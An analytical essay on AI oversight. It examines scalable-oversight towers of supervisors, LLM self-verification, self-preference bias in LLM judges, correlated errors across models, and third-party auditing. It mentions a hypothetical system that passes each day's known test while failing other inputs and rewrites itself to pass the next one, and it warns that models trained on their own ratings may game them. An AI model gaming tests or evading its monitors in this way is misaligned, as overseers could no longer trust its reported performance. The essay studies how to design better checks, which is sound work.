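Gumbau Mezquita considers a tower of supervisors, in which M₁ supervises an AI system M₀, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. He argues that a supervisor must be able to represent everything the system below it might do, so it must be just as powerful, and its own continued reliability is then undecidable too. On his account, a finite tower always has an uncertified supervisor at the top, and an infinite tower has no level where certification becomes possible. He directs this argument at *scalable oversight*, a research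 programme that aims to let weaker or comparable systems supervise stronger ones.

The proof goes from "no algorithm is right about all possible supervisors" to "nobody can certify this supervisor", which is a different claim. It also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself. The argument for that assumption shows at most that a supervisor must be able to run any program, and a system can do that without changing. For example, the Python interpreter runs any Python program and stays the same until somebody installs an update.

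He has a separate argument against weaker supervisors. Suppose that on day t a supervisor tests a system on the inputs from 0 to t. The system could answer those inputs correctly and all larger ones wrongly, then rewrite itself overnight to pass the next day's test. It would pass every test but always be faulty. The argument is correct, but it applies only to supervisors that judge a system by its answers to a limited set of inputs. A supervisor that reads the program can cover all inputs at once. A proof kernel is also far weaker than the model whose proofs it checks, but if the kernel is sound, it will accept no false theorem, however capable the model is. Gumbau Mezquita objects that systems required to attach a proof to each action will be unable to take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is a real drawback, but it does not make the systems less safe.

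Every chain of checks still ends with something that nobody in the chain has checked. This has little to do with computability. A shopkeeper tests her scales against a reference weight, and the maker of the weight tests it against a better one, but the testing stops somewhere. The chain is useful if people have other good reasons to trust the last item.

### Stronger axioms

An outside checker can use assumptions that the system lacks. For example, Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, but set theory can prove it. These extra assumptions are the only advantage of an outside checker that comes directly from Gödel's theorem.

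Even here, an outside checker's advantage comes from its assumptions rather than from being outside. A second computer that also runs PA can't prove PA's consistency either. The first computer could prove it if its owner added a suitable axiom, as Harrison did with HOL Light, but someone would still have to decide whether that axiom is true.

### Information the system lacks

The system that passes its daily test and fails on everything else needs to know the test in advance. Suppose the checker instead draws 500 inputs at random from those that occur in practice and keeps them secret. A system that fails on 1% of such inputs will pass all 500 tests with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Blum and Kannan's secret coin toss works for the same reason. Such secrecy is easier with an outside checker, because a system may be able to read a test stored in its own files.

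A checker can also find out something that the system has only guessed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave twelve language models code that the same twelve models had written for 177 programming problems. For each of 5,685 tests, a model had to say whether the code would pass. The researchers compared the answers with the true results. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 97%, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was the least accurate, at 46%. Running the code answers the same questions without any judgment, and the program that runs it is much simpler than any of these models.

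A model gains the same information by running its own code and reading the result, so the tool does not have to belong to anyone else. But the tests don't show how the code behaves on inputs they leave out.

### Two checkers who each miss one error in ten

A second checker also helps because it may make different mistakes. Suppose a manuscript contains 1,000 errors, and two proofreaders, Olga and Raj, each miss 10% of them. Olga reads it first and leaves 100 errors. If Raj's misses are independent of Olga's, he catches 90 of these and leaves 10, so together they miss 1%. But if they learned spelling from the same faulty dictionary and miss exactly the same errors, Raj catches none of the 100, and they still miss 10%.

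| How Raj reads | Errors Raj misses on his own | Olga's missed errors that Raj also misses | Errors left after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of Olga | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| With many of Olga's blind spots | 10% | 60% | 60 |
| With exactly Olga's blind spots | 10% | 100% | 100 |
| Carelessly, but independently of Olga | 30% | 30% | 30 |

A careless reader who misses different errors from Olga is thus more useful to her than a good reader who misses the same ones. Testing Raj alone would not reveal this, so an editor has to give both of them the same text and count the errors that Olga misses and Raj catches. Spivack's diversity theorem covers only the extreme case where all checkers have the same coverage, and gives no way to predict this count when their coverage partly overlaps.

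A second checker also adds false alarms. If Olga and Raj each independently mark 5% of correct words as wrong, the author has to recheck almost 10% of the correct words.

This example doesn't involve self-reference, and Olga could even do Raj's check herself. If she misses errors because her attention wanders, she will catch many of them by rereading the manuscript next week, but a second reading won't help if she never learned the right spelling.

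### Models checking their own answers

Language models seem to miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to recognise them. Research on whether they can correct themselves goes back to about 2023, when some groups reported improvements and others were sceptical. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 openly available models and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and factual questions.

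Lu and colleagues measured how much more often a model's answers are right after a checker has filtered them. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker approves 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so about 82% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker approved 90% of the wrong answers too, the gain would be zero, even though it still approved 90% of the right ones. Lu and colleagues tested this measure on 144 pairs of models by letting one model try again, up to ten times, until the other approved. The measure predicted the improvement well.

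Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a checker in the same family (such as a larger version of the same model), and most from a checker in a different family. The gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from another family. One would expect this if a good model's remaining mistakes are the ones it cannot detect.

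Another round of self-checking may add little because the newer models often check themselves while they work. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, against 1% to 2% for two older families. The small gain therefore doesn't mean that self-checking is useless. The largest model in the study had only 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

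Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, probably because a wrong answer there is often easier to recognise than to avoid. For example, anyone can see that a completed Sudoku has two sevens in a row, but checking a historical date requires knowing the date.

### Whether models prefer their own work

A judge might also approve its own answers because it is biased toward them. This bias is hard to measure, because a model that gives its own answers high marks may have written better answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns against comparing the marks without an independent measure of quality, such as human scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's marks for its own answers with "gold" judgments, used as a proxy for the answers' real quality.

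Not all judges favor their own answers. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found that the scores judges gave their own answers ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than those from other judges.

Pombal and colleagues avoided the problem of quality by looking only at cases where a program failed a test. They counted how often each judge wrongly said that the program would pass, then divided the judge's error rate on its own code by its error rate on code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no bias. The ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5.

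GPT-5 can have such a high ratio and still be the most accurate judge because its own code seldom failed. If it wrongly passed 2% of other models' failures and 40% of its own, the ratio would be 20, but its mistakes on its own code would hardly affect its overall accuracy. Those mistakes would matter a great deal to anyone using GPT-5 to check its own code.

It is less clear that the ratio measures preference. A model that misunderstands a problem will write code based on the misunderstanding, and may approve that code for the same reason, without any preference for its own work. Results on simpler requirements fit this explanation. When the judges only had to check instructions such as "use no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. But Pombal and colleagues also found that the bias was much worse when a judge had to choose between its own answer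 and another model's, which fits favouritism better. Both causes may contribute, and either is a reason to use another judge.

Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models from five families on the simpler requirements. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual models and less biased, though some bias remained. Including good judges mattered more than including different families. On medical conversations, where no program can mark the answers, GPT-5 rated its own performance about 4 points higher than a group of judges did, a gap that could reorder the leading models in a ranking. If developers train a model on its own judgments, it may get better at producing answers it rates highly instead of at the task.

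### How often models make the same mistake

Using another company's model as the checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

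When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from a firm called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

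Random choice is a low standard for judging whether two models' errors are related, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that even unrelated models will often choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better standard. For each question, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers coincide, then tests whether a given pair agrees more often than that. But a shared mistake does the same harm to someone who wants a second opinion, whether it comes from shared training or from a badly worded question.

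Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the scores of more accurate models, because they lost marks for being right where the judge was wrong. An outside judge can therefore be least reliable on systems more capable than itself, which are the ones people most want to check.

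In another experiment, up to 20 simulated firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom one model misjudged could not count on another firm's model to correct the mistake.

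A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If fifteen models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. But in this study, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote also counted the weaker models' answers as much as the best model's.

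At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the study concludes that the group "knows" the answer. That conclusion is too generous, because if each question has four options, at least one of fifteen people guessing independently would be right 98.7% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If each forecaster's errors average out to zero and are equally large, averaging three independent forecasts reduces the mean squared error by 67%. With a correlation of 0.2 the reduction is 53%, and with 0.77 it is only 15%.

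Part of this correlation would exist even if the models had no flaws, because all well-informed forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Even so, consulting all three models provides much less information than consulting three independent forecasters.

### Who pays the auditor

An outsider can also have different incentives. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which introduced the country's first third-party environmental audit system in 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement.

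The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*, a summary by the research network the economists belong to, 233 plants chosen at random received the new system and 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a common pool. Other inspectors repeated measurements to check the auditors' reports, and accurate auditors earned a bonus.

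Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading. The plants also reduced their emissions by 28%, mainly through cuts by the worst polluters. In 2015 the state regulator began to require that auditors be assigned at random, and a computer system now assigns them so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

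The auditors in both groups came from outside the plants, yet those under the old system gave false reports. The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, who checked them and what they earned for accuracy, so we can't tell from it how much each change mattered.

Theorems about self-reference do not explain these results. An instrument can measure the dust in a chimney, and neither that amount nor the size of a toy depends on the inspector's verdict. A plant owner might reduce emissions on the day of a visit, as Volkswagen's software did during tests, but an unannounced visit prevents this. Readings that cluster just below the limit suggest that the auditors knew what their clients wanted, not that they faced a question no procedure could answer. If they had faced such a question, paying them from a common pool would not have helped them answer it.

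The experiment also bears on the tower of supervisors. It added only one layer of inspectors to check the auditors, and the plants polluted less even though nobody had proved that the inspectors were reliable.

### Reasons from logic and reasons from experience

Some reasons for using an outside checker do not come from the theorems. Even if the theorems were false and a laptop could run a perfect certifier for all programs, the auditors the plants paid would still have had a reason to misreport. Two models that had learned the same false fact would still have agreed on it, and GPT-5 would still have overlooked faults in its own code until somebody ran the certifier.

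Logic gives two narrower reasons to use a stronger or different checker. A consistent system that contains enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency without further assumptions, and a program that one sound certifier must leave undecided may be easy for another to decide. The stronger or different checker could still run on the same machine and have the same owner.

The case for a checker that is outside in the ordinary sense, with separate staff, training and pay, therefore rests on experience. Experience is a better guide to choosing a checker because it also shows when an outside one adds little. A company that wants an outside checker for its model should collect known mistakes by the model, count how many the checker also misses, and find out whether the checker loses money by reporting the ones it catches.
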